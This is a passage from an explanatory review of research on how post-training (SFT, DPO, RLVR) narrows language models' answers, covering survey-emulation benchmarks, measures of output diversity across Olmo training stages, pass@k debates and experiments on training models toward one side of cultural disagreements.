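The indirect effect probably understates the harm on a post like ours, because the analysis uses one estimate of entropy's benefit for all questions. Extra entropy should help when people are divided and hurt when they agree.

A more serious problem is that SimBench took the base models' answers from the probabilities of the answer letters, but asked the post-trained models to state what percentage of the group would choose each option. Each pair therefore compares how well a base model emulates respondents with how well a post-trained model estimates their answers. The "direct effect" of +6.46 includes any benefit from the change of method, which may also account for part of the change in entropy.

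The researchers chose these methods to give each kind of model its best chance. Every post-trained model they tested both ways did much better when it stated percentages, and these models often scored far below zero on letter probabilities. If the researchers had scored both kinds of model on letter probabilities, post-training would have looked much more harmful. SimBench doesn't show how the base models would have done if they had also stated percentages.

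The tests of extra reasoning avoid this problem, because each model stated percentages in both conditions. With more reasoning, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose slightly, from 27.8 to 29.0, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 40.8 to 39.5. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-4.1's score from 34.6 to 33.1 and left DeepSeek-V3's almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that deliberate reasoning may be a poor match for the quick judgements that people often make. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated strongly with scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects (0.94) and much less with scores in competition mathematics (0.48). This suggests that getting better at mathematics, the usual subject of RLVR, does little to help models predict how people answer.

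### The same models asked both ways

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing comparison in *Emulate or Estimate?* by giving both tasks to base and post-trained models. They used 59 questions from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality, each with four possible answers. The three pairs of open models were Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and Olmo 3 with 7 billion and 32 billion. Each model had to represent the American public and six groups within it, namely Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

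For emulation, a model answered each question 100 times in its own words, without being given the four options. The base models completed an interview transcript in which the participant might already have said "I am a Democrat". The post-trained models were told to answer as a survey participant. Another language model then matched each reply to one of the options. For estimation, the models were given the options and stated a percentage for each.

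| Average error (lower is better) | Sampled answers: base | Sampled answers: post-trained | Stated percentages: base | Stated percentages: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The errors are total variation distances, and guessing equal shares for every answer would score 0.271. For Olmo 32B, post-training raised the error of sampled answers from 0.274 to 0.427 but lowered the error of stated percentages from 0.223 to 0.185. Qwen's errors moved in the same directions. The smaller Olmo model's sampled answers became less accurate, and its stated percentages did not improve. In all three pairs, the loss of accuracy in sampled answers was much larger than any gain in stated percentages.

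The base models' emulation was still mediocre. They beat an even guess on total variation distance in only 11 of the 21 combinations of model and population. They beat it on Wasserstein distance in 20, so even when they got the exact shares wrong, they tended to put their answers near the right part of the scale. The post-trained models' sampled answers were worse than an even guess on total variation distance in every combination.

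The post-trained models' answers varied little. Their replies had 8 to 14 times as many two-word phrases in common as the base models' replies, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the most accurate stated percentages, with an average error of 0.142. A post-trained model can therefore estimate these divisions fairly well, but the researchers did not test the model's sampled answers. Anthropic has not released a base version, so nobody outside the company can measure what post-training changed.

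The base and post-trained models still had different prompts, and some of these may have discouraged varied answers. One prompt asked the post-trained models for "the response that a person with the following attribute would give", which could be read as a request for the group's typical answer. But the prompt for the general public explicitly asked for the full range of American opinion, and the post-trained models still emulated it poorly. The post-trained Olmo 32B had an error of 0.429, against 0.253 for its base version.

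The scoring also introduced some noise. The model that sorted the replies agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a sample of 200, and between 13% and 21% of the base models' replies were unusable. A separate test with Qwen models of several sizes used the probabilities of answer letters instead of sorting replies. At every size, the base model again came closer to the survey results than the post-trained model did.

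All this evidence comes from one American survey on economic questions, and the models' training data includes text from several later years. Changes in public opinion since 2019 could have increased all the errors, but they don't readily explain why post-training had opposite effects on the two tasks.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches a model to play one character, a helpful assistant. When the model is asked to answer as a Republican, it gives an assistant's impression of a Republican, and every sample comes from the same character. When asked for percentages, the assistant treats this as a factual question and answers it well. But the results would look much the same if post-training had only made the models' answers less random, and the study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

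### How models exaggerate the differences between groups

Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how far apart each pair of groups was in the survey and in the models' sampled answers. A model that spread its answers evenly whichever group it was imitating would show no differences between groups. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models. The base models had therefore learned something about which groups disagree most. The correlations are rough, because the 15 pairs come from only six groups, and some of the groups overlap.

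On average, the base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them.

A loss of variety can directly cause this kind of exaggeration. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree with a statement, so the distance between the groups is 0.2. A model that always gives each group's most common answer would have every Democrat agree and every Republican disagree, which makes the distance 1. The model correctly shows Democrats as more likely to agree, but it omits the 40% of each group who hold the other view.

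Stated percentages were more reliable for some groups than others. Very conservative Americans were the only group for which post-training increased the total variation distance in all three pairs, though the increase for Olmo 32B was only from 0.210 to 0.215. The smaller Olmo model did worst. Its error rose from 0.268 to 0.370 for very conservative people, while falling from 0.235 to 0.175 for the general public. By Wasserstein distance, however, Qwen and Olmo 32B improved slightly for this group. Claude Opus 4.6 was also less accurate for very conservative people (0.174) than for very liberal ones (0.119).

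SimBench found a related weakness in five leading post-trained models. On questions that sharply divide demographic groups, all five scored lower when predicting one group's answers than when predicting the whole population's. The average drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they are (9.9 points) and smallest for groups defined by gender (1.2 points).

Even the best models often did worse than an even guess at predicting people's answers to questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy theories. The researchers suggest that developers' efforts to make models well-behaved may prevent the models from representing socially disapproved views. But GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 at predicting answers to a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, so any such effect isn't universal. This breakdown and the group results cover only post-trained models, so they can't show that post-training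 caused the problem.

### Several views in one answer

The surveys require a choice between fixed options, but a chatbot asked about our post could describe both readings in one reply. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested whether post-training makes such replies more common. They asked Llama 2 7B and its chat version 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and collected five answers to each. GPT-4 classified every answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

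Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat model gave many more "both" answers, and its five answers to a question agreed with one another more often. It showed less distributional pluralism than the base model but more Overton pluralism.

On a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues also found little useful content in the base model's answers that was missing from the chat model's. New content in the base answers was usually unhelpful, and a single chat answer contained much of the useful material spread over several base answers. They concluded that post-training mostly filters and combines what the base model already produces. In support of this, showing the base model three examples of good answers also made its answers more consistent, with no further training.

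This is reassuring, but GPT-4 judged which answers were helpful, and as a post-trained model it may undervalue a blunt statement of an unpopular view. The classification also did not check whether both sides of a question were worth presenting, and one of the questions was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. The chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long as the base model's, so they had far more room for a second view.

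In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked each American participant to consider three of 60 questions about politics, values and everyday life. Participants wrote their own view, voted on statements by other participants, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. The researchers grouped participants who had voted alike, and counted an answer as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating for it was at least 4.

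For example, participants held six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only support for stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%) would have a coverage of two sixths, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it would raise the score to 0.66.

The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, had average coverage between 0.35 and 0.42. A typical question had seven or eight viewpoints, so an answer covered roughly three. Combining the best answers from all eight models would raise coverage to 0.69, so different models often left out different views.

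Answers that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.52. Seven of the eight models scored lower, so their low coverage did not mean that they sided with the majority. The researchers suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes it harder for a large group's average rating to reach 4. On the 15 most political questions, the weighted scores ranged from 0.18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.54 for o4-mini.

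The rating question may also penalise balanced answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a one-sided answer often scores higher when people rate whether the whole response represents their view. A reader who finds our post hateful might give a 3 to an answer that explains that reading well but gives equal space to the opposite one. The paper instead tests whether the answer contains at least one view that clearly matches the person's own. Perhaps no answer could achieve full coverage under the original question, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of views were missing from the text.

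Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a replacement for the human raters and reported an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results on the political questions. But in each test they replaced the human ratings for only one model and kept them for the other seven, which makes a high correlation likely. If we rank all eight models by Gemini's predicted scores, the correlation is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked seventh in the human ratings but first in Gemini's. This supports Wu and Bodhwani's advice to check automated judges against people, particularly for perspectives the judge may not know well.

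Mundada and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, broke real online discussions into separate claims and measured how many of them a model's answer included. Answers included fewer of the claims when the prompt revealed what the user believed. A user who has already called our post hateful may therefore be less likely to be shown the other reading than someone who asks neutrally.

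Neither of these studies compares the models with their base versions. They show that the models' current answers leave out views that people hold, but the base models may have left out more, as Llama 2's base model did.

### One model family at three stages

Comparisons of released models are the right evidence for choosing a model to simulate survey respondents. But they can't show which step of post-training makes sampled answers less varied, and Grief-Albert and colleagues leave that question open.

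SimBench provides some evidence about stated percentages, because it scored the intermediate versions of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. OLMo 2's developers applied SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

| SimBench score | Base (letter probabilities) | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

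The base scores cannot be compared with the other three columns, which all use percentages the models stated. DPO lowered the smallest model's score by 8 points and raised the other two by 30 and 9, so preference training had no consistent effect on estimation. RLVR changed each score by less than 2 points, so at least in this family, rewarding verifiably correct answers had little effect on the models' estimates of how people's opinions divide. The scores do not measure whether RLVR made the models' sampled answers less varied.

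## Diversity measured at each stage of training

To find which stage of training makes a model's answers less varied, researchers have to sample many answers to the same prompt after each stage and measure how much the answers differ.

Research on this question began with RLHF, which Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 reduced variety both among a model's answers to one prompt and across its answers to different prompts. Later studies attributed the loss to DPO in stories, to the reward step in other creative tasks, and to SFT in reasoning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras review these studies in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* and point out that none of them separated the effect of the training method from the effect of the training examples.

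### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model and 12 models its developers had made from it by three routes.

The Think route produces a reasoning model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct route produces an ordinary chatbot through the same three stages, but its SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT, and left out the reasoning. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model and produces six models, which differ in what the developers rewarded (mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture) and in how long they were trained.

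The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, which ranged from arithmetic to story writing. They removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers.

Their main measure of diversity scores each prompt by the average distance between all pairs of answers to it. A small language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The distance between two answers is 0 if their embeddings point in the same direction and about 1 if the texts are unrelated. Suppose a model explains three times why our post is hateful. Two explanations are nearly identical, at a distance of 0.1, and the third makes a different argument, at a distance of 0.5 from each of them. The score is (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.37.

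This score measures how varied the text is, not how varied the verdicts are. Suppose 10 of a model's 16 answers are "Yes, this post is hateful" and 6 are "No, this post is not hateful", which is close to the annotators' split. The two sentences share most of their words, so their distance might be only 0.2. Half of all pairs of answers would differ, so the score would be 0.1. A model that always called the post hateful, but gave a new reason each time, could easily score 0.3.

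### Where the variety went

| Route | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RLVR | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks. SFT accounts for most of the loss in both full routes. Since SFT rewards a model for reproducing the spread of its examples, a loss this large suggests that the examples were very alike. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the Think route's reliance on two teachers. RLVR may still have contributed indirectly, because SFT would have passed on any narrowing of R1's answers caused by R1's own RLVR training.

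The Instruct figure for SFT combines two rounds of training, because the developers started from the Think model after its SFT. On a typical task, the second round restored about 40% of the diversity that the first had removed. SFT can therefore increase the diversity of a model's answers as well as reduce it, which is good evidence that the examples matter. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of teachers, because the second set of examples also differed in content and format, and nobody has varied the number of teachers alone.

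The order of the stages also affects how much diversity each one seems to remove. The Instruct model still had 62% of the base model's diversity when DPO began, and DPO removed more than a third of that. The Think model had only 38% left at that point, and DPO removed about a tenth of that. Neither model had much diversity left when RLVR began.

RL-Zero avoids this problem because RLVR starts from the full diversity of the base model. But the RL-Zero models may have kept 93% of that diversity only because training had changed them so little. They solved between 50% and 61% of problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. One of the two models with longer training is more informative. Its success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, although some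 of that gain may have come from learning the expected format. It still kept 97% of the base model's diversity on contested topics.

The kind of reward may also affect diversity. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and the one rewarded for working code kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues infer that more specific rewards narrow answers more. However, the model with the general mixture of rewards doesn't fit this pattern, since it kept only about 87% by the same calculation.

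### Answers on contested topics

The task most relevant to our post uses PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots about values and controversial subjects. The table gives two measures for 500 PRISM prompts.

| Model | Semantic diversity | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.408 | 1.09 |
| Think, after SFT | 0.100 | 1.04 |
| Think, after DPO | 0.089 | 1.07 |
| Think, after RLVR | 0.091 | 1.04 |
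| Instruct, after SFT | 0.141 | 0.93 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.096 | 0.97 |
| Instruct, after RLVR | 0.090 | 0.95 |
| RL-Zero (six models) | 0.367 to 0.400 | 1.06 to 1.09 |

Semantic diversity fell by 78% in both full training routes, mostly during SFT. RLVR changed it by only about one percentage point in each route, and the RL-Zero models kept between 90% and 98% of theirs. It was unclear from the theory whether the effects of RLVR on mathematics and code would carry over to disputed subjects, but in these models RLVR hardly affected the variety of answers.

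The contradiction score comes from a classifier trained on natural language inference. It is 0 if the answers all imply one another, 1 if they are neutral, and above 1 if they contradict one another more than they agree. The Think model's score stayed above 1, while the Instruct model's fell below it. Karouzos and colleagues take this as a sign that the Instruct model's answers had converged in stance as well as in content. But the differences are small. The classifier also compares the answers' first sentences with each other, then their second sentences, and so on. Because answers to PRISM prompts average more than 700 words, many of these pairs may be about different points. The researchers also say they cannot tell whether the Think model's contradictions reflect different views or incoherence.

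A user could easily miss that the Think model's answers on PRISM converged in meaning, because the variety of their words and phrases rose from 0.24 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A 78% fall in this measure does not show that 78% of opinions have disappeared, because the study has no human answers for comparison and some of the base model's variety was probably poor writing. Another language model used as a judge preferred the finished Think model's answers to the base model's in 94% of comparisons on PRISM. Grief-Albert and colleagues' survey results also give little reason to assume the base model's variety matches that of people, since their base models were often no closer to the public's answers than a guess spread evenly across the options.

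Writing out a chain of thought might itself push a model towards one answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty block of reasoning, so they answered immediately. On PRISM, the finished model's diversity rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. The researchers conclude that training had built the loss of diversity into the model's weights and that suppressing the reasoning does not recover it.

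The researchers' conclusion holds for contested topics but is too strong for summaries. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarise, diversity without reasoning rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries were also much worse, and the share that the judge preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38% to 13%.

### Removing errors or narrowing the choice

If a model used to give ten different wrong answers to a sum and now gives only the right one, the loss of diversity is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this kind of loss from other losses of diversity. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured diversity among all the answers and then among only the correct ones.

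On GSM8K, the base model's diversity score was 0.172 across all its answers and 0.135 across its correct ones. The finished Think model scored 0.051 and 0.050. Correct solutions also became more alike, so the removal of errors cannot explain the whole fall. The researchers estimate that narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the diversity loss on instruction following, 57% to 64% on mathematics and 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. On HumanEval it accounted for less than 10%, as almost all the loss came from removing programs that didn't work.

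These shares are approximate. Subtracting the researchers' reported average scores gives about 65% for MBPP, not 38%. Each model's score for correct answers also covers only the problems it solved at least twice, and the base model had fewer such problems.

The largest loss at the RLVR stage was in the Instruct model on GSM8K. SFT had removed 39% of the base model's diversity, DPO restored 21 percentage points, and RLVR then removed 37 points. Better accuracy explains little of this loss, since the share of correct answers rose only from 77% to 80%. Among correct answers alone, diversity fell from 0.137 to 0.074. RLVR can therefore considerably reduce a model's diversity on the kind of problem it rewards. But the same stage left the Think model's diversity on GSM8K unchanged, and the RL-Zero models kept 95% of theirs.

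PRISM has no answer key, so this method cannot divide its 78% loss of diversity into errors and legitimate alternatives. If the majority label were used as the key for a post like ours, every "not hateful" answer would count as an error, and losing that answer would count as better quality control. The method works for arithmetic because nobody needs the wrong answers represented, but on a disputed question people disagree about whether the minority answer is an error.

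The narrowing also makes repeated sampling less useful. A majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points, but raised the finished Think model's by only 0.4 points because its 16 answers were so similar.

### The same stages in other models

Olmo 3 is a single family, and the study covers a single size. OLMo 2 provides a partial check with different measures.

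*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measures diversity by feeding ten answers to the same prompt, one after another, into a separate base model. If the answers are alike, the earlier ones make the last one easier to predict. The score is how unpredictable the last answer remains, per byte of text, multiplied by a measure of how plausible the answers are, so that gibberish doesn't count as diverse. On 150 general prompts, the average score for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 fell from 0.481 to 0.329 after SFT, to 0.286 after DPO and to 0.281 after RLVR. SFT accounted for about three quarters of the loss and RLVR for less than 3%. The pattern was similar on 39 prompts chosen to invite varied answers.

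*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures diversity by the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a text. Base models often had a branching factor two to five times that of their post-trained versions. When the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 wrote stories, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which extends this work, reports the reverse order for the larger 13-billion-parameter model, where DPO reduced it by 25.6% and SFT by 14.9%. In another set of models, DPO and PPO (a standard algorithm for RLHF) had almost the same effect when applied after SFT, reducing the branching factor from 2.35 to 2.17 and 2.19 respectively.

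SFT is therefore not always the main cause of lost variety, even within one model family. Results were more consistent for the final RLVR stage, which removed little of the remaining variety, at least on average and on open-ended prompts.

A small intervention can narrow a base model's output. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, a large base model wrote answers, but a smaller chatbot supplied one word whenever the base model was unsure how to continue. Most of these words came near the beginning of an answer, and the branching factor then fell towards the level of a post-trained model. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from adopting an assistant's usual way of starting an answer, which fits Grief-Albert and colleagues' suggestion that post-training teaches a model to play one character.

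Post-training can also make a model less likely to say "I don't know". *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot left 1,136 factual questions unanswered, compared with 102 for a model of the same size fine-tuned on R1's reasoning and 103 for one trained with reinforcement learning. Again, supervised fine-tuning was enough to produce the change. On the questions that all three attempted, the two reasoning models were slightly less accurate than the chatbot.

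### The dispute over many attempts

A larger body of work examines whether RLVR narrows the set of problems a model can solve. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* at each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 256 attempts, that chance is 92% when *p* is 0.01 and 2.5% when *p* is 0.0001. Pass@*k* at high *k* therefore shows whether a model can still produce correct answers that it rarely gives.

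Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, code and questions about images. The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR version within 128 attempts. The researchers also read a base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning, so lucky guesses did not explain the result. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but causes it to lose others.

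*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decline to overtraining. RLVR typically samples about eight attempts per problem. If even one is correct, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts (the measure called pass@256). Further training on that problem therefore cannot raise pass@256 and only concentrates the model on solutions it already favours. In the paper's training run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the problems raised accuracy at one attempt from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training only on problems with no correct attempt raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. The loss seems to depend on how long developers train and on which problems, as well as on the type of reward.

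Other papers report outright gains. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that a model that reads images never solved certain mazes in 512 attempts, but after RLVR it solved about 10% of some of them. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that a model's range can both shrink and expand during the same training.

The most careful measurements come from Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, which found that many of the reported reversals were within the range of chance. Yang tested nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, under the usual limits on answer length. Only one passed a test for a real reversal, and only narrowly; none passed after a correction for multiple tests. The length limits also distorted the comparison, because base models ran out of space more often and the scoring counted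 their unfinished answers as wrong. With a generous limit and 1,060 new problems, two small models did fall behind their base model, somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, while two larger ones showed no clear loss.

Yang also found that the losses were concentrated in a few problems. One base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RLVR, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On average, hard problems became easier, but 2% to 3% of those the base model could solve became unsolvable, and these accounted for the whole deficit at high *k*. The model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to them, often the base model's most common mistake. In most cases, it still failed to reach the right answer when given a long stretch of correct reasoning to start from.

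These results show that an average can improve while a less common answer disappears completely from some items, which is the kind of loss that would matter for our post. The problems have correct answers, though, so the results don't directly measure opinion.

Yang trained several versions of one base model and gave them up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 problems. All four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts, while the one trained with SFT stayed ahead throughout. Yue and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning widened the range of problems a model could solve. These findings and the Olmo 3 results, where most of the narrowing happened during SFT, can both hold because SFT can teach a model to solve more problems while making its solutions more alike. Pass@*k* doesn't detect that loss of variety,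 since a problem counts as solved whether the model finds one solution or many.

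## Experiments that train a model towards one side

A model that always calls our post hateful may still be able to explain, when asked, why some readers would disagree. Measuring how varied its answers are does not test this ability. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested it directly in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by training models towards one side of a disagreement and then telling them to take the other.

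Default collapse is different from a loss of steerability. In default collapse, a model's answers concentrate on one view when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular view. A loss of steerability affects its answers when the prompt does ask for one. Default collapse can be harmless on its own. For example, a chatbot may reasonably suggest recipes with meat, as long as it changes its suggestions once the user says they are vegan.

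### One question, three prompts

The experiment used everyday questions from *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). Each has two possible answers, which stand for opposite ends of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. The six dimensions come from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. GPT-4 wrote the 2,953 questions, and research students checked them.

Suppose a model has learned to give individualist answers to questions such as which evaluation method is more effective in schools. The individualist answer is to judge each student on their own performance, and the collectivist answer is to judge the whole class on its results as a group.

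The default prompt tells the model to answer A or B from the perspective it would normally take. We expect it to choose individual evaluation. The steering prompt adds a principle, such as putting loyalty to the group first, and tells the model to follow it without exception, so the right answer is now to evaluate the whole class. The recognition prompt gives the same question and principle but asks only which answer fits the principle better, and states that the model's own preference doesn't matter.

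Dierking and colleagues showed the answers in both orders and averaged each answer's probability across the two. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions towards both sides, and as recognised only if it matched both principles to the right answers. A model that guessed would therefore score about 25% on either measure, and one that always chose the individualist answer would score zero.

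The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Google's Gemma-4 with SFT. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama-3.1 with RLHF. Each combination of model and method produced twelve versions per setting, one for each side of the six dimensions. The researchers trained the models on 1,417 questions and tested them on the other 1,536. The test set included every question about work and family, so the researchers could see whether the effects spread to topics absent from training.

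### From a new default to lost steerability

Before training, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88% of the test questions and recognised both sides on 76%. After three passes through the SFT data, it chose the trained side by default on almost every question. Steerability fell to 0.9% and recognition of both sides to 11%. The results were almost the same for work and family, where steerability was 1%, so the models had learned a general leaning and not just answers to particular questions.

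The researchers also removed the two options and asked for a few sentences on each question. Another language model rated the position these answers took from 1 to 7, where 4 is a balanced answer. In the third column of the table, 7 means full agreement with the trained side. In the fourth, it means full agreement with the opposite side, which the model had been instructed to take.

| Training updates (Llama-3.1, SFT) | Steerable, multiple choice | Free-form default | Free-form answer when told to take the opposite side |
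|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

The new default carried over to free-form answers, even though the models had trained only on multiple-choice questions. Steerability held up much better in free-form answers than on multiple-choice questions. After 48 updates, the models followed both instructions on only about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions, but they could still argue well for the opposite side in their own words. Even at the end of training, their free-form answers leaned towards the side they had been told to take. A test based only on multiple-choice questions would have greatly exaggerated the loss of steerability.

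The DPO runs show that a model can develop a one-sided default without losing much steerability if training ties it strongly enough to the starting model. GPT-4.1 mini's default became almost entirely one-sided at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest tie (an inverse temperature of 0.5) and fell below 25% with the weakest (an inverse temperature of 20). Ordinary preference training often uses a tie this weak or weaker.

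The RLHF results are less consistent. At an inverse temperature of 5, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side on 52% of questions, about what we would expect without training. At 50 and above, it did so on 86% to 96%. Multiple-choice steerability also fell faster with weaker ties. In free-form answers, however, the models with fairly strong ties were the least steerable, scoring 4.31 at an inverse temperature of 10 against 5.38 at 1,000. Dierking and colleagues accept that the loss in free-form answers tracked the length of training, not the strength of the tie.

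Training may simply have damaged some of the RLHF models. They had trained on full-sentence answers, and when the test asked for a letter, they gave A and B an average combined probability of 0.13 to 0.41. At the two weakest ties, about a third of their free-form answers were unusable. The SFT result is more secure, because steerability was just as low in the six versions that still gave A and B a combined probability of at least 0.8.

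### When a quarter of the labels disagree

All the labels so far favoured the same side. To imitate a divided population, the researchers flipped the preference label on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions before fitting the reward model. Each question had only one label, as in a project that sends each item to a single annotator. The table's reward-model figures are approximate averages over the test questions, calculated from the researchers' results for each dimension.

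| Labels for the majority side | Questions on which the reward model favours that side | Model's default is that side, inverse temperature 5 | Model's default is that side, inverse temperature 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 96% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 66% | 47% | 70% |

With a weak enough tie, a 75% majority had the same effect as a unanimous one. The model also amplified a 55% majority, but less, taking its side on 70% of questions. The 70% figure is the share of questions on which the model was more likely to give the majority's answer, so it doesn't measure how often the model would give the minority's answer if asked the same question repeatedly.

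Much of the amplification happened before the language model was trained. The flipped labels were unrelated to the content of the questions, so the reward model treated them as noise and learned the majority's general leaning. In a real population, disagreement often depends on the item and on who judges it, and a reward model might learn some of these patterns.

The milder result for the 55/45 population may be partly due to weak reward models. A reward model that fitted this split exactly would score the majority's answer 0.20 higher than the minority's. The reward models used were trained for only six or seven steps, and their gap was typically 0.01 or less. At an inverse temperature of 1,000, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by about 22,000 at the optimum. An accurate reward model would produce roughly the same factor at an inverse temperature of only 50. Better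 reward models could therefore amplify a slight majority even more.

### Cannot or will not

The recognition prompt is meant to test whether a model that fails to give the collectivist answer can identify which answer is collectivist. On most of the questions where steering failed, recognition failed as well. On a smaller set, the models identified the collectivist answer but did not give it when steered.

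Dierking and colleagues then took the twelve Llama-3.1 versions with collapsed defaults and trained them only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides. Recognition rose from 11% to 94% on the test questions, and steerability rose from 0.9% to 95%, although the training included no steering prompts. The models still chose their original trained side by default on 90% of questions. In free-form answers, they followed instructions slightly better than the untrained model had, with an average rating of 6.63. The training also had side effects. In one version, only 21% of the free-form answers were still usable, and another kept its trained default on only 35% of questions.

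These results suggest that SFT made the ability hard to elicit but did not erase it. A model that had lost the concept of collectivism should score about 25% on the recognition prompt by guessing, but these models scored 11%. They often picked the trained answer whichever principle the prompt gave, which looks more like a bias towards one kind of answer than a gap in knowledge. The free-form answers also suggest this, because a model can't argue for a position it can no longer represent.

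The recovery is weaker evidence, since training on correct answers for both sides could have taught the model the distinction again. The researchers also point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the improvement may be transfer between similar tasks. A sharper test would be to train the model to recognise one dimension, such as individualism, and then measure its steerability on another.

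Recognition is also less closely tied to steering than "cannot" implies. Before any training, Llama-3.1 could be steered on 88% of questions but recognised both sides on only 76%. On at least 12% of questions, therefore, it followed instructions whose meaning it had supposedly failed to recognise.

A second experiment, with survey questions from the Pew Research Center, makes the link look weaker still. The two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. The untrained model recognised both groups' positions on 13% of the political questions but was steerable on 46%. After SFT towards one group, recognition rose to 33% while steerability fell to 31%. Training on recognition again raised steerability, this time to 66%.

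An ability that only further training can bring back is of little use to a user. It matters a great deal to a developer, however, because a modest amount of extra training may restore the model's ability to present the minority's case without changing its usual answers.

### A target for how often each view appears

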